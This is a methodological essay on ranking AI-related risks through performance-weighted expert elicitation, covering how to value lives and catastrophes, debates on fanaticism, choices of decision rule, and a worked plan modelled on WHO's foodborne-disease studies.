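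Economists often derive a dollar value for preventing a death from what people will pay for a little more safety. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US regulators use values of roughly this size or somewhat higher. The two survey scales described earlier imply much lower values of $100,000 (Delphi) and $2.2 million (Forecasting Research Institute).

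Suppose AI-related medical errors have an expected harm of 2,000 deaths and $1 billion, and AI-enabled fraud has an expected harm of 100 deaths and $20 billion:

| Value of preventing one death | Medical errors | Fraud | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1.2 billion | $20.0 billion | Fraud |
| $2.2 million | $5.4 billion | $20.2 billion | Fraud |
| $13 million | $27.0 billion | $21.3 billion | Medical errors |

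The order changes at $10 million per death, so two panels could agree on every forecast and still rank these risks differently.

Privacy and democratic rights are harder to value because people rarely buy or sell them. The Delphi survey put "authoritarian lock-in" on the same level as a million deaths, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that 100 million deaths might be a closer match, which would give that harm a hundred times the weight.

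People may also disagree about whether such harms are bad in themselves. Fischhoff and Willis note that one person may consider any discrimination wrong, while another objects only if it damages people's health or prospects. Similarly, someone who cares about privacy only because leaks lead to fraud should give it no separate weight, since the fraud estimate already includes that harm. Someone who thinks a leak wrongs its victims even if nobody misuses the data should give privacy some weight of its own.

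Forecasting skill gives an expert no special authority over these choices. Experts' answers to a seed question about next year's fraud losses can be checked once the figures are published, but no data will settle how many leaked medical records are as bad as one death. This is another reason to ask experts to estimate deaths, dollar losses and leaked records separately. If they give a single severity score instead, performance weighting will give more weight to the best forecasters' values as well as their forecasts.

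Experts and the public seem to value different things. *Public participation in hazard management* (1991) reports that professional risk managers in the US judged hazards mainly by expected losses per unit of time, while the public cared more about long-term effects, unfair siting and a lack of personal control. Some of this disagreement may be about facts, but someone who knows the exact expected loss from a waste plant can still object to building it in the poorest part of town.

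### Do catastrophes deserve extra weight?

One argument for giving irreversible catastrophes extra weight is that people can't correct their mistakes afterward. If fraud costs twice as much as expected, a government can tighten the rules the following year, but no one could make such a correction after human extinction. Part of this difference belongs in the estimates of expected harm. If fraud costs $5 billion in the first year and countermeasures then reduce it by 20% a year, the five-year total is about $17 billion, not $25 billion. A forecast that leaves out people's ability to respond will overstate frequent harms compared with irreversible ones.

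Another argument is that some harms prevent recovery. A country can rebuild after losing a tenth of its power stations, but perhaps not after losing the institutions and skills it needs for rebuilding. A five-year estimate misses most of that lasting loss. Extinction would also prevent all future lives. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) describes the view that so many people might live in the far future that even a tiny chance of affecting it outweighs the near-term effects of our actions. Whether to count future people is a value judgement, but if organisers counted ten for each person alive today, extinction would be 11 times as bad as the deaths alone.

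Uncertainty about the model can also justify a higher estimate. Suppose a model puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the true probability is 1%. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the model's estimate, almost entirely because the model may be wrong. But organisers who have made this correction shouldn't add extra weight for the same uncertainty.

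Public aversion to many deaths at once is different, because it implies giving such events extra weight even when the estimates are correct. A simple way to add this weight is to raise the number of deaths in each event to a power slightly above one. With a power of 1.2, an event that kills a million people counts as much as about 16 million separate deaths.

The objection is that identical deaths should count equally. With the same power of 1.2, an event that kills 400 people counts as about 1,300 separate deaths. A regulator who followed this rule would prevent that event rather than 1,000 deaths in separate accidents, so 600 more people would die. Large disasters can do additional damage, for instance by overwhelming hospitals, but experts can estimate that damage directly.

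Vivid scenarios may also have inflated the estimates. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, cites evidence that people often overestimate a probability when examples come easily to mind. An expert who has just read a detailed story about an AI-made virus may therefore overestimate its probability, and giving that risk extra weight would compound the error. But people can also underrate small risks. Wilkinson cites a study in which many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

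Finally, extra weight for possible catastrophes takes attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Those harms often fall on people with little power to avoid them, such as a benefits claimant whose payments stop because of a software error. A total in dollars doesn't reflect this, because $500 counts the same whether the victim is rich or poor. Fischhoff and Willis accept "a life is a life" as a reasonable starting point, but they describe ethical arguments for giving more weight to risks that people didn't choose. Most victims of an AI catastrophe wouldn't have chosen the risk either, so this argument doesn't automatically favour present harms. Giving more weight to harms that fall on disadvantaged people would favour them more clearly, at least when the catastrophe would affect everyone.

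### Should very small probabilities count at all?

Ranking risks by expected harm can make any risk a priority, however unlikely, if the possible harm is large enough. Wilkinson illustrates this with a choice between two charities. A $2,000 donation to one would certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other does speculative research that has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>.

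Philosophers call the general principle **fanaticism**. It holds that any chance of a gain, however small, is better than a modest certain gain if the possible gain is large enough. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) also states the principle for bad outcomes, where it justifies large sacrifices to make an extreme disaster very slightly less likely.

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Someone who always follows expected value will, in some situations, almost certainly end up poor and close to death for no benefit. Gambles with a high expected value pay off on average over many repetitions, but each person has only one fairly short life. Wilkinson replies that moral decisions are different because many people make them, so the successes and failures can average out.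 This reply works less well for extinction, because extinction would leave nobody to make the later decisions.

Any such rule needs a threshold, and Kosonen shows how widely the proposals differ. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people usually ignore. His contemporary Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks the right threshold can vary from person to person. The lowest tournament estimate mentioned earlier for an AI catastrophe by 2030, 0.01%, equals Buffon's threshold and is 200 billion times Monton's.

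A threshold also makes the answer depend on how organisers divide the list. If they split a catastrophe into 100 scenarios, each with a chance of 1 in 20,000, every scenario falls below Buffon's threshold, yet the chance that one of them happens is about 1 in 200. Kosonen gives a similar example in which someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. The chance of hitting any particular person is negligible, but the bullet will probably hit somebody. If an AI product gave each of its 100 million users a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury, it would injure about 100 people.

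Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism altogether has even stranger consequences. Most people would prefer a 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives to the certainty of saving one. The same kind of trade can be repeated, each time accepting a very slightly lower chance of saving vastly more people. After about 14 million trades, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. People who want to stop somewhere must hold either that, at some point, no number of additional lives can make up for a tiny reduction in the chance of success, or that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

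A stranger problem with rejecting fanaticism is that it can commit you to a choice you know you would reverse if you learned more about ancient history. Suppose you judge an action by the total value of everything that ever happens, and you are extremely uncertain how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley. Wilkinson shows that, if this uncertainty has a suitably heavy tail, a long-shot gamble can give you a better chance than a safe option of reaching *any* given total, so you should prefer the gamble. But if you reject fanaticism, you also know that you would prefer the safe option once you learned what life there had been like, whatever the answer was, even though your choice can't affect the past.

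Wilkinson concludes that it is better to accept fanaticism, and later defended a related argument from objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Others find that conclusion just as hard to accept. Barrett points out in *In Defence of Moderation* that it would oblige people to spend their lives pursuing tiny chances of infinite value. Kosonen thinks the paradoxes show that we must give up some seemingly compelling principle of rationality.

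Organisers of an AI risk ranking can mostly avoid this dispute, because published estimates for AI catastrophes are generally far above the probabilities that trouble philosophers, and Monton's threshold would exclude none of them. For much smaller figures, Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* offers a more practical reason for caution, that evidence usually can't determine such probabilities. No expert on AI has evidence that distinguishes a chance of 1 in 100 million from 1 in 10 billion, yet the choice changes the expected harm a hundredfold. The earlier example of a faulty model shows the danger of automatically rounding both to zero, so it seems better to list such risks separately as too uncertain to rank.

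### Three rules, three different priorities

Even with agreed estimates and exchange rates, organisers still have to choose a rule for turning them into priorities. Here are three invented risks over five years, with the best available measure against each:

| Risk | Expected harm | Chance of catastrophe | Cost of the measure | Harm it would prevent | Harm prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
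| Investment fraud | $25 billion | 0% | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.50 |
| Attack on a power grid | $10 billion | 1% | $2 billion | $4 billion | $2 |
| Benefit payments stopped in error | $5 billion | 0% | $100 million | $2 billion | $20 |

Fraud comes first by expected harm. If the organisers set a ceiling of 0.5% on the chance of any catastrophe, the grid attack comes first because it is the only risk above the ceiling. The benefit errors come first by harm prevented per dollar, although they are the smallest risk on the list.

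Knowing the size of a risk isn't enough to decide where money will do the most good. According to Saeri and colleagues, the international risk-management standard ISO 31000 recommends effort in proportion to expected harm. Following that recommendation would give fraud five times as much money as benefit errors, even though a dollar spent on the fraud measure prevents only an eighth as much harm as a dollar spent on benefit errors. Participants in the Delphi survey were asked how far mitigations would reduce each risk but not what they would cost, so the results can't support a ranking by harm prevented per dollar.

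Buying measures in order of value for money can also go wrong if the organisers can't buy part of a measure. With $2.1 billion, they would buy the measures against benefit errors and fraud, which would prevent $4.5 billion of harm and leave $1 billion, too little to protect the grid. If they skipped fraud and protected the grid instead, they would use the whole budget and prevent $6 billion of harm. So they should compare combinations of measures.

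Figures per dollar also depend on estimates of how well each measure works, which may be even less certain than estimates of the risks. And they compare only the measures being considered. A measure that prevented one AI-related death for every $2 million would look worthwhile if preventing a death is valued at $10 million. But Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that donations for malaria nets prevent a young child's death for about $3,710, so the same $2 million would prevent more than 500 deaths. This comparison matters more to a charitable foundation, which can fund malaria nets, than to an AI regulator, which usually can't.

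### Limits on tolerable risk

Under a ceiling like the one in the example, some risks are unacceptable even if the same resources would prevent more harm elsewhere. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea partly to the treaties that ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines outright.

Safety-critical industries often combine hard limits with probability estimates. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared five fields: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five require firm guarantees against the events they consider unacceptable and use probabilities to assess the rest. Touzet and colleagues want the same approach for AI, but nobody understands current models well enough to give many firm guarantees. They suggest that independent experts check developers' risk estimates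 and that regulators then compare the estimates with limits set in advance.

Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, considers the risk of an accident that kills at least 50 people intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The hypothetical grid attack has a chance of about 1 in 500 a year, so if it killed 50 people, its risk would be ten times this limit. But the British limit is for a single industrial site, and it would be much stricter if applied to all AI-enabled attacks on a country's power grids combined. Before using this number, organisers would need to decide whether their own limit covers one AI model, one company or the whole technology.

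A limit can also give extra weight to catastrophes. If the limit for accidents that kill 5,000 people were 1 in 500,000 a year, it would allow 0.01 expected deaths a year, the same as the limit for accidents that kill 50. A limit of 1 in 50 million would allow a hundredth as many. Experts can help estimate whether a risk meets either limit, but Touzet and colleagues leave the choice of limit to democratic deliberation.

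### Ranking by members of the public

*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) describes a way to organise that kind of deliberation. Risk experts define the risks, choose the characteristics that matter and describe each risk on a standard summary sheet. Groups of ordinary people then use the sheets to rank the risks. The researchers designed a test with 22 health and safety risks at an imaginary middle school, about as many as the 24 subdomains in the MIT repository. When 218 risk managers tried it, their direct rankings were fairly consistent with rankings based on the importance they gave each characteristic.

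On an AI panel, the summary sheets could give the pooled estimates of deaths, financial losses and privacy breaches, along with who would bear the harm and whether it could be reversed. Members could rank the risks alone, discuss their reasons, and rank the risks again. They should also say how they would trade one harm for another, such as how large a financial loss they consider as bad as one death. Without those answers, nobody could tell whether a member ranked fraud low because they cared less about money or because they didn't believe the experts' estimate. If a member's rankings don't fit their answers, they can reconsider either one.

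Public consultation alone may not produce priorities. Fischhoff and Willis describe Healthy People 2010, a US government programme that received 11,000 public comments and had 467 objectives in 28 areas. It selected a short list of leading indicators, but gave no guidance for cases where two of them competed for the same money. Local groups had to decide, so the outcome could depend on who was invited and who controlled the agenda.

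A formal ranking method makes those choices more visible, but it can still favour people who are comfortable with numbers. The experts who write the summary sheets also have considerable influence, since a panel is unlikely to give much weight to a harm the sheets leave out. Organisers could reduce this problem by letting panel members add characteristics before they see any estimates. They should also recruit people from groups that AI systems already harm. When they publish the average of members' exchange rates, they should include the range, because an average alone could hide deep disagreement about values.

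## How would a full exercise run, from list to priorities?

No one appears to have turned a broad list of vague AI risks into a ranking based on judgments from experts who have been tested. The World Health Organization (WHO) has come close in another field, twice using the Classical Model to help rank hazards in the world's food. A small team working on AI could copy much of what it did.

### The foodborne disease study

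WHO wanted to compare 31 hazards, including viruses, parasites and chemicals, by how much harm they do through food. Most of them also reach people in other ways, such as through water or contact with animals. Havelaar, Kirk and colleagues (2015) explain in *World Health Organization Global Estimates and Regional Comparisons of the Burden* that specialists judged that 12 of the hazards come only from food. For the other 19, WHO asked experts what share of cases came through each route in each of 14 parts of the world.

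*World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* (Hald, Aspinall and colleagues, 2016) describes the recruitment. The organisers asked people in international food-safety networks to nominate experts, who could then nominate others. They emailed 299 people, enrolled 100 and got usable answers from 72, all unpaid. Most who dropped out lacked time. The organisers didn't select people by their publications, because that would have excluded public-health field workers and food-safety staff in poorer countries.

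Each hazard had a panel of 6 to 15 people. Experts could join several panels and often chose which regions to cover, so the 72 people formed 134 panels, of which 112 were distinct. Related hazards shared a set of seed questions, so there were nine sets, with ten to twelve questions each. For one seed question, experts estimated the rate of *Campylobacter* infection that an EU report would give for 2012. Facilitators asked each expert the seed questions by telephone, and the experts had to answer without looking anything up. They then had four weeks to answer the target questions, using any sources they liked.

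In *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016), only four of the 72 experts (6%) had a statistical accuracy above 0.05 on the seeds, compared with 29% of experts in other recent studies. Performance weighting roughly doubled the pools' average informativeness, from 0.52 to 1.14, but lowered their accuracy somewhat. It had the higher combined score in 69% of the distinct panels (Hald and colleagues give 62%), compared with 97% in the 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. The 69% comes from an in-sample comparison, which favours performance weighting. Aspinall and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the compromises that a worldwide exercise required, such as remote interviews by newly trained facilitators. The study is therefore good evidence that performance weighting is feasible for many hazards at once, but only modest evidence that it improves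 the answers.

WHO used the performance-weighted shares wherever their accuracy was acceptable. To rank the hazards, it first estimated the total illness and death from each one, mostly from published data. It measured these totals in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one lost year of healthy life. It then multiplied random draws from the totals by random draws from the experts' shares, so the result reflected the uncertainty in both. If a hazard caused 1 million DALYs and the experts attributed half of its cases to food, it would enter the ranking at 500,000. The foodborne total for all 31 hazards was 33 million DALYs, with a 95% interval from 25 to 46 million.

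An AI panel would have a harder job. The food experts estimated shares, which can't exceed 100%, and WHO already had estimates of the totals. AI experts would have to estimate the totals themselves, and SaferAI's cybersecurity experts disagreed most about open-ended quantities. Even the food experts' shares were sometimes doubtful. They put the foodborne share of hepatitis A in rich countries at about 42%, while four national studies put it at 6% to 12%. These figures don't strictly contradict each other, because some of the studies left out infections caught abroad and the panels' own ranges ran from a few per cent to over 75%. But if the national studies were right, ranking hazards by the central estimates alone would have put hepatitis A several places too high.

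### Private estimates before and after discussion

The food experts never met. A panel on AI needs some discussion, because its members will often read the same question differently. The IDEA protocol, which Hemming and colleagues describe, includes a discussion but doesn't require agreement. Its name stands for four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and gives a private first estimate.
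2. **Discuss.** The experts see one another's estimates, compare their evidence and clear up misunderstandings.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second private estimate, which can be the same as the first.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates, usually with equal weights.

Keeping the second estimate private makes it easier to disagree with senior or talkative members. SaferAI used this protocol for its ransomware exercise.

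Users of IDEA often ask experts for four things about each quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and how confident they are that the truth lies within that range. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces overconfidence compared with asking for fixed quantiles. However, the Classical Model needs the same quantiles from every expert. Suppose an expert gives a range of 20 to 60, a best estimate of 40 and a confidence of 80%. The organisers could stretch the range proportionally to 90%, giving 17.5 to 62.5, but the expert might not agree with those figures. It seems simpler to ask for the 5% and 95% quantiles first and the median last, which keeps the order of IDEA's questions and avoids the conversion.

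### A plan for a small team

Suppose a team of three (a coordinator, a facilitator and an analyst) wants to rank 12 outcomes. They recruit 24 experts in three groups of eight, one each for crime and security, work and society, and AI failures. Hemming and colleagues report that groups of 5 to 12 typically improve on individual judgements, with diminishing returns above that. Each group estimates four outcomes. The times below are rough guesses, except the time the seeds take to resolve, which matches the draft set described earlier.

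| Weeks | Step | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Screen the list and rewrite the chosen entries | None |
| 3–8 | Recruit experts, write seeds and hold a trial run | None |
| 9 | Train the experts and collect their seed answers | 2 hours |
| 10–12 | Collect first private estimates | 3 hours |
| 13 | Hold a discussion in each group | 2 hours |
| 14 | Collect revised private estimates | 1 hour |
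| 15 | Publish a provisional ranking with equal weights | None |
| 31 | Score the seeds, pool the estimates and rank the outcomes | None |
| 32–34 | Review and publish the results | None |

At $300 an hour, the experts' time would cost about $58,000, and the team's salaries over eight months would probably cost more. WHO's second exercise took far longer, running from December 2023 to October 2025, and involved 146 experts and 29 hazards (Pires, Mughini-Gras and colleagues, 2026, *World Health Organization attribution of burden of foodborne diseases to transmission pathways*). But a national exercise can be much smaller. *Source attribution of foodborne pathogens in the Netherlands using structured expert elicitation* covered 26 pathogens, and its experts received the calibration questions at a workshop.

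**Screening.** Colson and Cooke note that experts aren't needed where good data exist, and that measuring an uncertainty may not be worthwhile if it has little effect on the decision. So the team can estimate self-driving car crashes from the mandatory reports. For every other entry, it can ask whether any plausible estimate would change the team's next step. Rare catastrophes will usually stay on the list because plausible estimates of them differ so much. The team should publish the entries it leaves out, with reasons, so that readers don't assume those risks aren't dangerous.

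**Recruiting.** WHO got usable answers from about a quarter of the people it first approached. At that rate, the team would need to approach about 100 people to get 24. Asking experts to nominate others is efficient, but they may well nominate colleagues who think as they do. AI experts are divided enough for this to matter, so the team should start with nominations from both concerned and skeptical people and fill places in each group from both sides. It should also include some superforecasters. Asking candidates a short question about overall AI risk before they join would show whether the groups are balanced.

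**Training.** Experts need to practise giving quantiles before their answers count. Every expert in *Estimates of disease burden caused by foodborne pathogens in contaminated dairy products*, a study of contaminated milk in Rwanda, watched a 25-minute video first. Hanea and Nane suggest practice questions on a neutral subject such as the weather. They warn that some experts give 0% as their 5% quantile for a small percentage, or give the same number for two quantiles. A facilitator should catch both errors during practice. The specialists who help write the seeds should also try the whole questionnaire beforehand, to find ambiguous wording and see how long it takes.

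The experts should answer the seed questions alone. Discussion would make their answers more alike, so the scores would do less to separate good judges from bad ones. The drawback is that the weights would then be based on answers given without discussion but applied to estimates made after it. The team can check whether this matters by also applying the weights to the first-round estimates, made before discussion, and comparing the rankings.

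**Review.** In WHO's second exercise, committees of specialists looked for implausible results. Experts had to explain outlying answers and could revise them. The committees saw these explanations without names. For one parasite, *Toxoplasma gondii*, the answers were inconsistent with its life cycle, so WHO used figures from its first exercise and a companion study instead. This kind of review is risky for AI because reviewers can rarely check answers against an established fact like a life cycle. Reviewers who think a 10% chance of catastrophe is absurd could pressure experts to lower it. Reviewers should question only misreadings and arithmetic or factual errors, and the team should also publish the ranking from before the review.

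Pires and colleagues required at least four experts for each combination of hazard and region. When too few experts answered, WHO used answers from similar regions. AI risks have no obvious equivalent of a neighbouring region, so an outcome with fewer than four estimates should stay unranked.

### Rules to fix in advance

The team has to choose its weighting rule before it sees any estimates. Otherwise, it could try several rules and keep the one that gives the ranking it expected. Hanea and Nane describe the Classical Model's aim as "rational consensus", in which experts and organisers commit to a method beforehand even though they may not agree about the answers.

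Hemming and colleagues report that participants in such studies usually agree to use whichever pool gets the highest combined score on the seeds. But that comparison is in-sample, so it is a weak test. The team could instead commit to performance weights for frequent harms and equal weights for catastrophes, where seeds give little evidence of who is right. It should still publish both results for every outcome. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, one of the WHO studies, calculated both but reported the performance-weighted results.

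The written rule should also cover the cut-off for accuracy, the largest weight any expert can have, and what happens if hardly anyone passes. Only four of WHO's 72 experts scored above 0.05, so a fixed cut-off at that level would probably have left some panels with no experts. WHO instead chose a separate cut-off for each panel by optimisation. A sensible fallback is to use equal weights if fewer than three members of a group pass. The team should also say in advance how it will turn estimates into priorities, for instance by expected harm or by harm prevented per dollar.

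**Conflicts of interest.** WHO required every expert to sign a declaration of interests and turned two people away over possible conflicts. It also barred the leaders of its hazard committees from the panels. An AI team could bar its own staff and funders, but excluding everyone with a stake in AI would remove many of the people who know the systems best. AI company employees may own shares in their employer, and campaign group employees may depend on public concern about AI. Both could take part if they declare these interests and the team also publishes the ranking recalculated without each group's answers. Readers could then see whether the order changes and judge how much the conflict matters.

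**Anonymity.** Someone at an AI company may not want to state publicly that its product has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and few experts would want a very poor calibration score published next to their name. The team can publish a list of the participants and, separately, every answer and score under a code. It should edit written reasons that would identify their author. One person should keep the key that links codes to names, so the team can match later answers to earlier scores. Hanea and Nane also recommend publishing all the questions, including the seeds.

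### How to report an uncertain ranking

Even a careful panel's estimates will be too uncertain to rank every risk from first to last. *WHO estimates of the global, regional, and national burden* (Lake, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2026) attributes 2.25 million DALYs to *Shigella* and 2.15 million to *Campylobacter*. Both uncertainty intervals run from about 1.1 million to more than 3.5 million, so the estimates give little reason to rank one above the other.

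It is harder to report the order when one estimate is much more uncertain than the other. Suppose risk A has median harm of $5 billion and a 90% interval that extends by a factor of 2 each way. Risk B has median harm of only $0.5 billion, but its interval extends by a factor of 100 each way. If both distributions are lognormal (meaning that the logarithm of the harm follows a bell curve) and independent, the results are:

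| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Median harm | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 90% interval | $2.5 billion to $10 billion | $5 million to $50 billion |
| Chance of being the larger harm | 79% | 21% |
| Expected harm | $5.5 billion | $25 billion |

The 79% calculation starts with the standard deviation of each logarithm. A bell curve's 95% quantile is 1.645 standard deviations above its median, so the standard deviations are ln(2)/1.645 = 0.42 for A and ln(100)/1.645 = 2.80 for B. The standard deviation of the difference is the square root of 0.42² + 2.80², or 2.83. The medians are ln(10) = 2.30 apart, which is 0.81 standard deviations, and a bell curve has 79% of its probability above a point 0.81 standard deviations below its median.

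The expected harm of a lognormal distribution follows from its median and the standard deviation of its logarithm, *σ*:

*Expected harm = median × exp(σ²/2)*

This multiplies A's median by only 1.09 but B's by about 50. A will probably turn out to be the larger harm, but B has more than four times the expected harm. Since A ranks first by median and B ranks first by expected harm, readers need both figures, along with the intervals.

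B's lead also depends on outcomes that the experts were hardly asked about. About 88% of its expected harm comes from losses above $50 billion, its 95% quantile, where the estimates come only from the lognormal curve. If the analyst capped losses at $50 billion, B's expected harm would drop to about $5.6 billion, almost the same as A's. The team should ask the experts directly for the chance of losses above $50 billion and above $500 billion before announcing that B comes first.

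For a longer list, the analyst can draw one value from each risk's distribution, rank the values, and repeat this 10,000 times. The share of draws in which a risk comes first, second and so on shows how uncertain its rank is. Risks with a common cause, such as very fast AI progress, should have correlated draws.

These shares are easy to misread. B comes first in 21% of draws, which estimates the chance that it will turn out to cause the most harm, not the chance that it belongs first in a ranking by expected harm. To test that ranking, the analyst should recalculate it leaving out one expert at a time, with different caps on the loss, and with both sets of weights. If B ranks first in every version, its place is fairly secure, unless the whole panel shares the same error.

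### When the two weightings disagree

Here is an invented ranking of five risks by expected harm:

| Risk | Equal weights | Performance weights | Published tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a power grid | $30 billion (1st) | $9 billion (3rd) | Upper |
| Investment fraud | $25 billion (2nd) | $22 billion (1st) | Upper |
| Medical errors | $12 billion (3rd) | $14 billion (2nd) | Upper |
| Benefit payments stopped in error | $2 billion (4th) | $1.5 billion (5th) | Lower |
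| Extortion with fake images | $1.5 billion (5th) | $2 billion (4th) | Lower |

Every risk changes rank between the two weightings, so neither order deserves much trust. But the three largest risks are the same in both. Each of them is at least $9 billion under either weighting, while the other two risks are at most $2 billion. The team should publish the two tiers and list the risks within each tier alphabetically. It should also keep both columns available, so that someone choosing between grid protection and anti-fraud measures can see how much the answer depends on the weights.

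Tiers don't work when the two sets of weights rank a risk very differently. If performance weights had cut the grid attack to $1 billion, for example, it would be first in one column and last in the other. Putting it in a middle tier would be wrong, because neither set of weights supports a middling estimate. The team should list it separately as disputed, give both figures and explain the gap. The cause might be one expert who gave a high estimate and did badly on the seeds, in which case the team should review that expert's reasons. A disputed risk is also a good candidate for further research, since a better estimate could move it from the bottom of the list to the top.

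### When to ask again

WHO published its first estimates in 2015 and its second in June 2026. An 11-year gap would be too long for an AI ranking. For example, AI had nearly reached the LEAP experts' year-end forecast for software tasks before their spring 2026 survey closed.

Every estimate should therefore have an expiry date. Six months seems reasonable for outcomes that depend directly on what AI systems can do, such as cyberattacks, and a year for slower ones, such as job losses. The team should also name events that would trigger an earlier review, such as an official figure that falls outside the panel's 90% range or the first AI-enabled cyberattack to cause more than $1 billion of damage. These dates and triggers are guesses, and the team can adjust them once it sees how much the estimates change between rounds.

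For an update, the same experts need to revise only the outcomes that have expired, starting from their previous answers and reasons. Each round also adds new seeds, because figures such as reported fraud losses are published every year. After three years, an expert might have answered 45 seeds instead of 15, which would make the weights much less dependent on luck. The team should still replace some of the experts each time, or the panel will lack people who understand newer systems.

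A ranking can change because the method changed as well as because the world did. WHO's headline figure rose from 33 million DALYs for 2010 to 57 million for 2021, but the second exercise covered 42 hazards instead of 31. The additions included inorganic arsenic and lead, the two that now cause the most harm. When Lake and colleagues recalculated every year since 2000 with the new list and methods, they found that the total had fallen over that period. An AI team that adds a risk or rewrites a question should likewise recalculate its previous ranking where it can, and state which changes come from new evidence, new wording or new experts.
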